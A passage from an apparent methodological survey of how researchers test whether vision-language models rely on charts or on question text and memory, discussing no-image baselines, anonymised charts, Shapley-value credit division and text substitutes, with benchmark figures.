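On layer binding, by contrast, most models fell most of the way to chance, as one would expect if the answer depends on the colours and positions in one particular chart. Some of the fall came from invalid answers, though. MiniCPM-V-4.5 gave 114 responses out of 315 that matched no option, and Zhong and colleagues counted them as wrong. Picking at random for those would have raised its score from 26.7% to about 37%. Qwen3.5-27B gave no invalid answers and still scored 72% without the chart, so it gets a lot from the questions that the smaller models don't.

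InternVL3-8B scored higher on visibility ordering without the chart (67.7%) than with it (56.3%). There are only 96 of these questions, each with two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% on average, with a standard error of about 5 points. Luck is therefore unlikely to account for the 67.7%, or for the 36.5% that Qwen3.5-27B scored without the chart. The most likely explanation is that each model has a fixed bias about what usually sits in front of what, and only InternVL3-8B's bias suits these charts.

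The same model also scored 7 points higher on layer attribution without the chart. So including the chart apparently made it worse at two of the three tasks.

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, six open-weight models scored 40 to 69% on existing benchmark questions with the image and only 5 to 9% without it. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 69.3% to 8.7%, a ratio of 0.13. Singla and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four harder questions for each image, and no model scored above 10% on any of these without the image.

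The format explains much of the contrast with Zhong and colleagues. The models had to write out an answer, and another model judged whether it matched the correct answer. Guessing rarely worked because the models had no options to choose from, and the prompt contained no definitions to reason from.

This result may not hold for charts alone, however. Only 120 of the 540 images are in the "Chart/Graphic" category, which mixes charts from ChartQA with science diagrams, tables and pictures of objects to count. Singla and colleagues don't break the no-image scores down by category, so the score on charts could be higher or lower.

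They also conclude that the text alone cannot answer these questions. That goes too far, because the only evidence is that six fairly small models failed. They didn't test the larger commercial models because of the cost, and those are the most likely to remember a fact from a published chart.

In an earlier run, Ahmed and colleagues asked five larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, questions about documents and infographics with the image deleted. Nearly all of the questions were open-ended. Average accuracy on documents was 12% without the image and 89% with it. On infographics it was 34% without and 88% with. An infographic usually presents facts about the wider world, and a model may have learned some of these in training, but it could not have learned the date on a particular scanned letter. Published charts are probably more like infographics, though this is a guess.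 That is the reason to take names out of the question as well as removing the image, as Li and colleagues did with charts.

These averages leave out questions where a model returned nothing. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images, so the averages describe the other four models much better than they describe GPT-5.5.

### Deleting the questions that models answer blind

If some questions don't need the image, one remedy is to find them and throw them away. Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure for this, called B-Clean:

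1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole set without images.
2. Delete each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Run all the models on the remaining questions, with images.

(An optional extra step trains a text-only model on the deleted questions and on the benchmark's training set, and deletes whatever that model can answer too. Asadi and colleagues didn't use it.)

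Cleaning three benchmarks with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro removed about three quarters of their questions. MicroVQA shrank from 1,042 questions to 240, MedXpertQA-MM from 2,000 to 514, and MMMU-Pro from 1,730 to 428.

Most of those deletions could be luck. Suppose three models know nothing and guess independently among four options. Each is wrong with probability 0.75, so all three are wrong with probability 0.75³ = 0.42. The procedure would delete the other 58% of the questions, even though their text contains no hint of the answer. It would delete 49% with five options and 88% with yes/no questions. Adding models makes this worse, and with ten it would delete 94% of a four-option set.

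The overlap between the models' correct answers helps show how much of the deletion could be luck. If some questions in a set could be answered without the image and the rest could not, the three models would tend to get the same ones right. On MicroVQA, the models got 43.8%, 44.9% and 32.1% right without images. If their successes were independent, at least one model would be right on 79% of the questions. The actual figure was 77%, so there was almost no overlap beyond chance, and it seems unlikely that the procedure found a stable group of bad questions there. The other two sets had more overlap (74% against an expected 82%, and 75% against 85%).

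Ahmed and colleagues tried the same rule with their five models. It flagged 61% of their multiple-choice questions, but it would have flagged 70% with five random guessers. They conclude that the counts for multiple-choice and yes/no questions aren't very informative. The rule flagged 17.5% of the open-ended questions, which is a more meaningful number because guessing doesn't help there.

On the questions that remained in the cleaned MicroVQA, scores with images fell from 68.8% to 23.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 63.5% to 22.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 61.5% to 15.4% for GPT-5.1. Each question has five options, so GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from random guessing.

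The filter itself can produce this, because it keeps only the questions that GPT-5.1 answered wrong without the image. If GPT-5.1 can't interpret a microscope picture and gives the same answer it gave without it, that answer is wrong on every surviving question, so it scores zero on them instead of 20%. The cleaned set therefore has more questions where the obvious guess is wrong than a neutral sample of questions that need the image would.

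The 15.4% score is 37 right answers out of 240. Guessing would give 48 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. The score is low but could still be chance, so it doesn't support a strong conclusion by itself. The other two models scored slightly above the 20% expected from guessing.

Asadi and colleagues also note that the models' ranking changed on two of the three cleaned sets, which they take as a sign that answers that didn't come from the images had inflated the original rankings. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, but they had started only 0.4 points apart. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 went from 8 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1 point behind. GPT-5.1 probably did lose its lead, but a 1-point gap on 428 questions doesn't establish which model is better.

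B-Clean can only be used to compare the models that took part in the cleaning. A fourth model tested later on the same 240 questions would have an advantage, because nobody had removed the questions it could guess without the image.

### Needing the image and using it

Ahmed and colleagues give a precise meaning to the idea that a set of questions needs its images. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. They define

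β = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H measures uncertainty. H(A | Q) is how uncertain the answer remains once the question is known, and H(A | Q, V) is how uncertain it remains when the image is known too. The difference is the information that only the image supplies.

In the Brackwell example, if the four options are equally plausible without the chart, H(A | Q) is 2 bits (two yes/no questions would identify the answer). The chart determines the answer, so β is also 2 bits. If the wording rules out two of the options, β is 1 bit. If the prompt includes the sentence from the annual report, β is zero because the chart adds no information.

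When β is small, a model that ignores images can provably do nearly as well in ordinary training as one that reads them, because the gap between their best achievable training losses is exactly β. So ordinary training does little to make a model use the image when the text is usually enough to predict the answer.

β is a property of the questions and has nothing to do with any particular model. The no-image test gets at something like it, roughly, through the scores of whichever models happen to take it. (Ahmed and colleagues warn that the accuracy gained from the image isn't an estimate of β.) Whether a model *uses* the image is a separate quantity, which they define as

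G = E[ KL( p(· | Q, V) ‖ p(· | Q, V′) ) ].

Here p is the model's probability for each possible answer, V′ is another image that could have come with the same question, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. G is zero exactly when changing the image doesn't change the model's probabilities.

Suppose two models both score 93% on layer attribution with the chart and 92% without it, about the same as MiniCPM-V-4.5. One may use the chart every time and get the answer its prior knowledge would have given, while the other may ignore the chart. Removing the chart can't distinguish them, because both then rely on the same prior knowledge. Their accuracies match in both conditions, so the differences and ratios between conditions match too.

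Researchers can learn somewhat more from a gap between the two scores. InternVL3-8B scored 7 points lower on layer attribution when it was shown the chart, so something about the chart must have changed its answers, unless the extra sentence in the no-image prompt did. A model can therefore use an image that doesn't help it. Many answers can also change without changing the score, if as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so it helps to compare the answers one by one. To measure G itself, an experimenter has to keep an image in the prompt and change what it shows.

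## Removing names as well as the image, and dividing the credit

Deleting the image leaves the company, the country or the year in the question, so a model can still recall the answer. Some researchers therefore remove the names as well, from the question and the chart. If the model then misses a question that it had answered correctly without the chart, it was probably using the names to recall the answer.

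Li and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test procedure in *See or Recall* and ran it on the May 2024 release of GPT-4o. That model's scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the procedure is still useful, and later studies have run parts of it on newer models.

### How many right answers needed the chart

Li and colleagues first ran a no-image test on VLAT, ChartQA and VILA, a question bank written with a language model's help. They report the share of questions in each set that GPT-4o answered correctly and the share for which it needed the chart. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

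| Set | Answered correctly | Needed the chart | Share of right answers that didn't need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAT | 67.9% | 35.8% | 47% |
| VILA | 67.8% | 21.2% | 69% |
| ChartQA | 84.5% | 68.5% | 19% |

On VLAT, GPT-4o got 36 of the 53 questions right but needed the chart for only 19 of those 36. It scored almost the same on VILA (first column) but needed the chart much less often. It needed the chart most often on ChartQA, probably because ChartQA has no answer options to choose from and the answer is often a number that few people outside the chart's publisher would know.

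Luck can also make a question look as if it needed the chart, when a model that can't read the chart guesses right with it and wrong without it. With four options and one try at each version, the probability of this is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%.

### Four versions of every question

Li and colleagues ask each question with and without the image, and with and without the names and other context that connect the chart to the real world, which gives four versions. The table shows what these would look like for the Brackwell chart, and what GPT-4o scored on VLAT, averaged over 30 runs.

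| Chart | Names and context | The Brackwell question | VLAT average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The original chart, and "What were Brackwell's sales in 2023?" | 0.576 |
| Yes | No | The same bars without the title, with neutral labels, and "What is the value of A in period 5?" | 0.552 |
| No | Yes | "What were Brackwell's sales in 2023?" | 0.427 |
| No | No | "What is the value of A in period 5?" | 0.374 |

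(The 0.576 and the earlier 67.9% come from different runs. Ten points is a big gap for one model on the same 53 questions, so small differences between any of these figures shouldn't carry much weight.)

"Context" here can be text printed on the chart or text that accompanies it. The company's name appears both on the chart and in the question, so it has to be removed from both. The numbers on the axis stay, because nobody could read off a value without them.

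Li and colleagues then use a decision tree, a fixed series of comparisons between the four accuracies, to decide whether a set of questions tests chart reading. If the model does well only when it has the chart, and does about as well without the names as with them, it is reading the chart. A set of questions can fail this test in three ways.

- The model does well with neither the chart nor the names. It must be getting the answer from the form of the question or from habits about what answers tend to be right, which Li and colleagues call inductive bias.
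- The names help. The model scores clearly better with them than without them, which suggests that it is recalling facts about the subject.
- The names hurt. The model reads the anonymous chart well and does worse when the chart has its real title, because what it remembers about the subject gets in the way.

On VLAT, GPT-4o seems to be a mediocre chart reader more than a model that relies on memory. The names add about 5 points to its score without the chart and about 2 points with it, while the chart adds 15 to 18 points. With neither, GPT-4o scores 37.4%, which is within the range expected from pure guessing, somewhere between 25% and 50%, because VLAT mixes four-option and true/false questions.

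This is slightly at odds with the earlier count, in which 17 of the 36 right answers didn't need the chart. The four averages suggest that many of those 17 were guesses and only a few came from recall.

### Oil prices and websites

An average like this can hide very different kinds of questions. For example, one VLAT question asks for the price of oil in a particular month of 2015, from a line chart of monthly prices. Newspapers reported oil prices throughout the year, so a model may well have learned that a barrel cost around 50 dollars. It is less likely to have learned one month's price to the cent. The rough figure is enough to pick the right option when the options are far apart, but the model has to read the line when they are close together. Without the words "oil" and "2015", the model can't use what it learned in either case.

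Another chart is a treemap, which shows websites as nested rectangles. Websites with more visitors have bigger rectangles, and each one sits inside a larger rectangle for its industry. Most people could name a very popular website, or say that a bank belongs under finance, without looking at the chart, and a model can too. Once the websites are renamed A, B and C, the model has to compare areas and look at which rectangle contains which.

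So researchers should pay more attention to the anonymous version if they want to know whether a model can read treemaps. They might prefer the original if they want to know whether the model will help somebody understand a real treemap, since people also use what they know when they read charts.

### When the names do harm

Li and colleagues also tested charts with invented data. Removing the context raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 42.4% to 62.8% (a table in the paper gives 44.2% and 62.4%, a similar increase). The model could read many of these charts, but it gave a different answer when the real names were attached, presumably the one it remembered.

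If this is right, a low score on a chart with invented data understates how well a model reads, and a high score on a chart with true data can overstate it. An experimenter with only the version with names would have concluded that GPT-4o read these charts badly.

Newer models still do this, some of them a lot. In *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) redrew VLAT-style charts to contradict well-known facts, then asked models 48 questions about them with and without the identifying names. GPT-5.5 gave the chart's answer 75% of the time without the names and 49% with them. The rate fell from 83% to 49% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 72% to 33% for Llama 4 Maverick, and only from 94% to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

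They also asked the questions with no chart at all, to check that the models knew the facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the true answer 89% of the time and GPT-5.5 85%. Gemini therefore had at least as much to recall as GPT-5.5 did, and followed the chart anyway. How much a model knows doesn't settle how much its memory will interfere. (Redrawn charts are a test of memory in their own right, and a later section takes them up.)

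On the ordinary VLAT, where the charts match the facts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 94.9% and GPT-5.5 80.1%. Lee and colleagues set the models' reasoning controls to the lowest level and asked for a direct answer, which probably lowered some of the scores. GPT-5.5 scored 93.9% when the prompt asked it to describe the chart first.

### Measuring the floor or calculating it

Lee and colleagues didn't run Li's fourth version, the anonymous question with no chart. They deal with guessing by arithmetic instead. If S is how often the model picks the target answer to a question, W is how often it picks any of the wrong ones, and D is the number of wrong options, the corrected score for the question is

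max(0, S − W / D).

For a question with four options, D = 3. A model that picks at random has S = 0.25 and W = 0.75, so its corrected score is 0.25 − 0.75 / 3 = 0. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.7 − 0.3 / 3 = 0.6.

The formula assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer spreads its choices evenly. Suppose that it has a favourite instead, for instance because one option sounds more likely, and that it picks this favourite every time however the options are ordered. If the favourites are right on a quarter of the questions, the model scores 1 on those. On the rest it would score −1/3, and the average would come out at zero as it should:

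0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1/3) = 0.

But the formula cuts negative scores off at zero, so the average is 0.25, and a model with no relevant knowledge gets credit for a quarter of the test. Running the anonymous question without the chart measures such undeserved credit directly, however the model tends to answer. This takes one more run per question, which seems worthwhile.

### Removing a name also rewrites the question

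Removing the names may make a question harder or easier for reasons other than the loss of recall, although the design assumes that nothing else changes. "What is the value of A in period 5?" might be harder than "What were Brackwell's sales in 2023?" because it is abstract and people rarely write like that, or easier because the model has fewer words to match against the chart.

One of the ordinary text questions in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) asks which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science. The anonymous version replaces "Europe" with a code, which makes the question unanswerable because nobody knows which region the code stands for. In other cases the score changed even though the procedure had found no names to replace, so some of the difference between two conditions can come from the rewriting itself.

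For charts, this matters most when the two effects are about the same size. GPT-4o's 2-point loss on VLAT after the names were removed could reflect lost recall, slightly worse questions, or lost recall partly offset by easier questions. The 20-point gain on invented data is much harder, though not impossible, to explain by wording, since the rewriting would have to make the questions far easier.

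One could check whether the unnatural wording of neutral labels lowers the score by using plausible invented names instead. "What were Dunmore's sales in 2023?" reads as naturally as the original, but the model learned nothing about Dunmore in training. If the scores with invented names and neutral labels match, the wording probably didn't cause the drop. Years are harder to replace, since any realistic year brings its own associations.

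Some charts, such as maps, can't be made anonymous. VLAT includes a map that shades regions by value, and such a map is still recognisable from its outline after every label is removed. Deforming the outline would turn it into a different kind of drawing. Maps therefore have no "chart without context" condition, so the four-way comparison can't be completed for them.

Price charts may have a milder form of the same problem. The header in Hu and colleagues' charts is easy to erase, but the price level on the axis and the shape of a famous crash might still be enough to identify the stock. A careful experimenter would also rescale the prices, for instance so that each chart starts at 100.

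Finance researchers who work with text already remove identifying details to avoid look-ahead bias, in which a model asked for a "forecast" uses what it already knows about the outcome. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) lists studies that remove firms, people, products or dates from news and company documents. As the title suggests, this can also remove information that a forecaster would legitimately use. For example, a bank and a biotech company may deserve different forecasts even if the candles on their charts are identical.

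Another way around the problem is to write new questions about new charts and leave the names in. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt VLAT this way in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* and kept the answers private during testing. Claude Opus 4.5 got 79.9% right, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 93.7%. This approach avoids rewriting questions as algebra, and the models can't have memorised the test. They may still know something about the charts' subjects, and the answer options may still give hints, so a run without the charts would have been useful.

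### What removing and adding each measure

The four accuracies also make it possible to divide up the credit for a score. Write A(both) for the accuracy with the chart and the context, A(chart) and A(context) for the accuracy with only one of them, and A(neither) for the accuracy with neither. The effect of *removing* the chart is what the model loses when the chart goes and the context stays:

A(both) − A(context).

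The effect of *adding* the chart is what the model gains when it had nothing before:

A(chart) − A(neither).

People tend to treat these as the same thing, and they are only the same if the chart is worth as much with the context as without it. The gap between them is the interaction:

interaction = A(both) − A(chart) − A(context) + A(neither).

The interaction is negative when the two inputs overlap, so that having one makes the other less useful, and positive when they work together. For example, suppose a chart has two unlabelled coloured lines and the text gives the colour for each company. With either input alone, the model might have to guess and score 0.25, while with both it might score 0.85. Adding the chart without the text then does nothing, removing the chart when the text is present lowers accuracy by 0.60, and the interaction is 0.60.

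The Shapley value is a compromise between the two effects. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley came up with it in the early 1950s, as a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members. Each member gets the average of what they add over every order in which the group could have formed. With two inputs there are only two orders, chart first or context first, so the chart's Shapley value is

½ [A(chart) − A(neither)] + ½ [A(both) − A(context)].

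The two Shapley values always add up to the total gain, A(both) − A(neither), while the effects of removing or the effects of adding may not. The numbers for GPT-4o's VLAT averages are as follows.

| Input | Effect of removing it | Effect of adding it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | 0.576 − 0.427 = 0.149 | 0.552 − 0.374 = 0.178 | 0.164 |
| Context | 0.576 − 0.552 = 0.024 | 0.427 − 0.374 = 0.053 | 0.039 |

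The total gain is 0.576 − 0.374 = 0.202, and the chart accounts for about four fifths of it. The interaction is −0.029, a slight overlap that makes sense if GPT-4o could answer a few questions either from the chart or from memory.

The interaction is very small, though. One VLAT question is worth 1/53, or about 0.019, so the interaction amounts to about a question and a half. Thirty runs reduce the run-to-run noise, but they don't add charts or questions to the sample. The chart's 0.164 amounts to nearly nine questions and is much more reliable.

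### The chart and the numbers behind it

The gap between the effects of removing and adding an input is much bigger in finance, where the chart and the text often contain the same information. A candlestick chart plots the numbers in a price table, so a model given both still has the prices if either one is removed.

In a hypothetical forecasting test, a model predicts whether a stock will rise or fall. It is right 60% of the time with the chart alone, 60% with the price table alone, 60% with both and 50% with neither.

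| Method | Credit to the chart | Credit to the numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one input | 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 | 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 | 0 |
| Adding one input | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shapley value | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Removing the inputs one at a time would suggest that neither matters, although the model performs at chance when both are removed. Adding them one at a time would give a total gain of 0.20, twice the actual gain. The Shapley values do add up to the actual gain, and the interaction of −0.10 shows that the two inputs are complete substitutes.

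This even split doesn't mean that the model relied equally on the chart and the table. Suppose one model reads the chart whenever there is one and uses the table only when there isn't, while a second model does the reverse. They have the same four accuracies, so the formula gives the chart 0.05 in both cases, even though with both inputs present the first model uses only the chart and the second uses only the table. The split is even because a fairness rule requires identical credit for inputs with identical effects. To see which input each model follows, the experimenter has to give it a chart and a table that disagree.

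If a study removes the chart from an input that also includes a table of the same prices, and the score doesn't change, the model may still have been reading the chart when it was there. The reverse study, which gives the model only the chart, can show that the model is able to forecast from the chart alone, but not that it uses the chart when the table is also present.

Two inputs can also hold the same information without being equally useful. Sun, Li and Wattenberg (2025), in *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 raw data from synthetic datasets, with and without a chart of it. Both models described the data more precisely and accurately with the chart, even though it added no new information. A cluster of points is easier to find in a picture than in a column of numbers, for a model as well as for a person. The effect of removing a redundant chart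 can therefore be well above zero, and researchers have to measure it because they can't infer it from what the inputs contain.

### More than two inputs, and noise

Financial studies often mix three inputs or more. The general formula, as *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives it for whole types of input, is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S) ],

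where p is the number of inputs, S runs over every combination that leaves out input j, and val is the model's score with a given combination. For a chart, a news story and a price table, the chart's value puts a weight of 1/3 on what it adds to nothing, 1/6 on what it adds to the news, 1/6 on what it adds to the prices, and 1/3 on what it adds to both. All of this takes 2³ = 8 runs, and ten inputs would take 1,024.

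Some of the runs the formula needs may not exist. For example, Zhang and colleagues' forecaster can't run without the price series, so the formula can't divide the credit among its charts, prices and news. It could still divide the credit between the chart and the news, with the prices always present. The chart's share would then measure how much the chart contributes to a model that already has the prices.

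These quantities are also noisy. If each of the four accuracies has an independent standard error of s, a Shapley value for two inputs also has a standard error of s. The interaction has a standard error of 2s, because it adds and subtracts all four accuracies without averaging. With the 4-point error that seemed plausible for stock forecasts on 16 dates, the made-up chart's credit would be 5 points, give or take 4, and the interaction −10, give or take 8. The real errors should be somewhat smaller, since all four conditions use the same stocks and dates and some of the random error cancels out. But a study would need many more dates to divide the credit reliably.

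### Swapping, averaging and masking

Researchers developed methods for dividing credit between images and text before models could hold a conversation about a chart. They tested mostly on photographs, videos and social media posts, and none of the papers below was about charts. The methods apply to any model with two kinds of input, though each has its own problems when applied to charts.

The perceptual score, from Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, measures how much accuracy a model loses when its image comes from a different test question. The experimenter shuffles the images among the questions, asks everything again, and averages over several shuffles. The score is

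P = (A₁ − A_swapped) / Z,

where A₁ is the accuracy with the right images, A_swapped is the accuracy with the shuffled ones, and Z puts the result on a common scale. Gat and colleagues suggest two choices for Z. One is the room above a model that always gives the most common answer, and the other is simply A₁.

Suppose a model scores 80% with the right charts and 50% with shuffled ones, and always giving the most common answer scores 40%. The raw loss is 0.30. Dividing it by the most common answer's error rate gives a perceptual score of 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50, and dividing it by the model's accuracy gives 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. The second score is one minus the ratio that Asadi and colleagues use, with a wrong image in place of a missing one, so it also fails to correct for lucky guesses. In 2021, Gat and colleagues found that more accurate models for answering questions about photographs tended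 to use the image less than their predecessors.

Shuffling always gives the model a real image, so it can't refuse because the image is missing. But *SHAPE* (2022) points out that some of the swapped-in images come from questions with the same answer as the original and others from questions with a different one, and that these push accuracy in opposite directions and partly cancel. This is a serious problem with yes/no questions, where about half of the swaps bring in an image from a question with the same answer. With charts, most swaps also create obvious mismatches, such as a question about Brackwell's sales beside a map of unemployment, and a model may react to the mismatch instead of answering.

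Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, asked something a little different, namely whether a model combines the text with the image or just adds up two separate hunches. Their method, EMAP, takes a trained model and works out what it would predict if it could only add. It runs the model on every pairing of a text with an image, including the mismatched ones, and replaces the model's score for each possible answer with

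(average score for this text over all images) + (average score for this image over all texts) − (overall average).

If accuracy survives, the model didn't need to combine the inputs. If accuracy collapses, it did.

A small example shows why chart questions should fail this test. Take two charts, one in which bar A is taller and one in which bar B is taller, and two questions, "Is A taller than B?" and "Is B taller than A?". A perfect reader scores "yes" as +1 when the question fits the chart and −1 when it doesn't:

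| | Chart where A is taller | Chart where B is taller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is A taller than B?" | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| "Is B taller than A?" | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every average is zero, so the adding-only version can only guess in all four cases, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Neither the question nor the chart alone helps predict the answer. Hessel and Lee also found large drops on questions about photographs. LXMERT, a vision-language model of the time, fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on one set and from 60.3% to 41.0% on another. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.4% and 18.1%, so adding alone accounted for some of LXMERT's accuracy. But on several sets of social media posts, accuracy barely dropped, even for models that could have combined text and image.

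EMAP is hard to use on today's chart benchmarks. It needs one fixed list of answers for all questions, which most of these benchmarks don't have. The number of runs also grows with the square of the number of questions, so 727 questions would take 528,529 runs. Even if accuracy collapsed under EMAP, that wouldn't show which part of the image the model had combined with the question. Finding the printed "48" above the bar for 2023 takes both the question and the image, and so does judging the bar's height.

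Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, have a similar aim but go beyond a single interaction number. They split the information behind a model's answers into four parts: what the image and the text both supply (redundancy), what only the image supplies, what only the text supplies, and what appears only when the model has both (synergy). An interaction measured in information equals synergy minus redundancy, so it can be zero because both are absent or because both are large and equal. Estimating them separately is an improvement because it distinguishes these cases. To estimate the parts, they replace the image's vectors, and then the text's, with random noise of the same average size and spread, and measure how the model's probabilities for the answer options change.

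Across 26 open models and four sets of questions, none of them about charts, redundancy and image-only information were always small. The models relied heavily on synergy for two sets, one on general visual questions and one on spotting objects. They relied more on the text alone for the other two, one of which was medical. A useful next test would be charts that come with their price tables, where redundancy ought to be large. It is hard to say how well the method would work there, because it summarises the image by the average of all its vectors, which may not preserve which bar is which.

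*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) works at the level of single tokens. Parcalabescu and Frank object to all measures based on accuracy, because accuracy doesn't capture a model's use of the image when its answer is wrong. For example, the model that answered 40 because it looked at Brackwell's bar for 2022 scores zero both with and without the chart. Removing the chart doesn't change its accuracy, so the model appears not to have used the chart at all.

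Their method therefore looks at the model's output, such as the probability of the answer that it gave, and ignores whether that answer is right. It treats each image patch and each piece of text as a player, hides random combinations of them, and estimates a Shapley value for each one from how the output changes. It then adds up the sizes of these values, without their signs, for the image and for the text:

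image share = Σ|φ| over image patches / Σ|φ| over all tokens.

If two image patches have values of +0.3 and −0.1 and two words have values of +0.2 each, the absolute values add up to 0.4 on each side, so the image share is 50%. The calculation uses absolute values because a patch that pushed the model towards an answer and another that pushed it away could otherwise cancel and appear to contribute nothing.

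Among the older models that Parcalabescu and Frank tested, CLIP used images and text about equally, LXMERT relied more on the image, and versions of ALBEF relied more on the text. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) applied the method to models that write out their answers, and also compared the tokens that mattered for an answer with those that mattered for the model's explanation of it.

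The image share is a proportion, so it doesn't show whether the image mattered a lot or whether neither input mattered much. MM-SHAP also hides patches by blacking them out, and a line partly covered by black squares may look like a different line. It counts everything that arrives as pixels as image, including printed text. If the answer depends on the patch with the printed "48" and not on the bar under it, the image share is high, and a model that only copies labels looks like a model that reads charts.

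## Replacing the chart with its words or its numbers

Researchers separate the printed words from the drawn marks by replacing the chart with a text version and asking the same question. If the model does just as well, the question can be answered without whatever the text version left out.

### Three replacements for one chart

Suppose the Brackwell chart has bars for 2022 and 2023, an axis marked at 0, 25 and 50, and no numbers above the bars. An experimenter could replace it in three ways.

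| Replacement | What the model gets | What the comparison with the chart isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text only | "Brackwell, sales in millions of dollars, 2022, 2023, 0, 25, 50" | What the drawn marks and the layout add to the words |
| Full data table, as text | "2022: 40, 2023: 48" | What the model loses by having to get the numbers out of a picture |
| Picture of the table | The same two rows, as an image | The difference between bars and written numbers when both are pixels |

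If 40 and 48 were printed above the bars, the chart's text would also contain the data, so the first two replacements would be nearly the same.

The picture of the table is useful because going from a chart to a text table changes two things at once. The numbers turn from bar heights into digits, and the input turns from pixels into text. With all three scores, the gap splits into two parts:

A(text table) − A(chart) = [A(text table) − A(table picture)] + [A(table picture) − A(chart)].

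Suppose a model scores 90% with a table as text, 80% with a picture of that table and 60% with the chart. Of the 30-percentage-point gap between the text and the chart, 10 points come from working from pixels and 20 from reading bars. *Cross-Modal Consistency in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) paired pictures of tables with the same tables typed in LaTeX, a text format. Researchers who give a model a chart and a text that contradicts it have also used pictures of tables as a control. The chart studies below don't test a picture of the table.

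### How far the printed words go

In May 2025, Tang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write down all the text in each chart, such as the title, the caption and any printed values, without seeing the question. They told it not to estimate values that weren't written out. Then they gave it the question and the text it had written down, without the image.

On ChartQA, Claude scored 74.1% from the notes and 87.4% from the images. On ChartMuseum, it scored 15.2% from the notes and 61.3% from the images. The images raised its score by 13 points on ChartQA and 46 on ChartMuseum. The gap is presumably smaller on ChartQA because many of its charts have their values written on them.

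As with the no-image test, the 13-point gap is a rough measure of how often Claude needed more than the chart's words, and it may have used the bars more often than that. Some of the 74.1% must also come from the question and from recall. There was no run with the question alone, but GPT-4o answered about 16% of ChartQA without the chart in Li and colleagues' test, so the chart's words probably account for most of the 74.1%.

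A low score from notes could mean only that the notes were bad. Tang and colleagues checked this with people and found that even accurate and complete notes on ChartMuseum charts didn't give a person enough information to answer. However, Claude was allowed to record colours in the notes, so the text included a little visual information, which would make text look slightly more sufficient than it is.

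Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *HakushoBench*, did run the question alone. They wrote 2,053 questions about charts, tables and infographics from Japanese government reports. A separate program transcribed each image. Qwen3-VL-8B then scored 42.6% with the image, 28.2% with the transcription and 6.1% with neither, so the transcription supplied about 60% of what the image added:

(28.2 − 6.1) / (42.6 − 6.1) = 0.61.

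The other 40% can't simply be credited to drawn marks, because 422 of the benchmark's images are tables, which have no bars or lines. A transcription may not preserve which number belongs to which row, and a model then does worse for reasons unrelated to reading a chart. Sugiura and colleagues conclude only that the questions need "visual and layout understanding".

### A printed number is in the image but not in the bar

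A model that copies the "48" above Brackwell's bar uses the image but does not read the bar's height. If somebody drew the bar at half its height and left the label unchanged, the model would still answer 48.

This matters most for charts with few written numbers, such as candlestick charts. Someone who read only the printed text on one would learn the stock's code and rough price range, but not whether the price had been rising or falling.

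ChartMuseum's questions come with labels for this distinction. The people who wrote them marked each one as best answered visually, as mainly a matter of reasoning in words, as answerable either way, or as needing both ("synthesis"). The ChartMuseum leaderboard gives these scores, in percent:

| Model | Visual (510 questions) | Synthesis (133) | Either way (234) | Text (123) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
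| GPT-5 mini (high) | 52.6 | 62.4 | 73.5 | 89.4 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 64.7 | 70.1 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 53.7 | 64.7 | 68.4 | 88.6 | 62.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.6 | 55.6 | 69.2 | 88.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Thinking | 38.8 | 47.4 | 57.7 | 82.1 | 49.7 |

All five models do 35 to 43 points worse on visual questions than on text questions. These are different questions, so by itself the gap could mean that the visual ones are harder. The human scores make that unlikely. On a sample of 100 questions, with three people answering each and the majority deciding, people got 93% overall and 56 of the 57 visual ones. (Individuals ranged from 76% to 96%.)

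The "text" label is looser than it sounds. Suppose that the notes had been enough for all the "text" and "either way" questions, and that Claude had answered these as well as it did with the image. It would then have scored about

(0.886 × 123 + 0.692 × 234) / 1,000 = 27%

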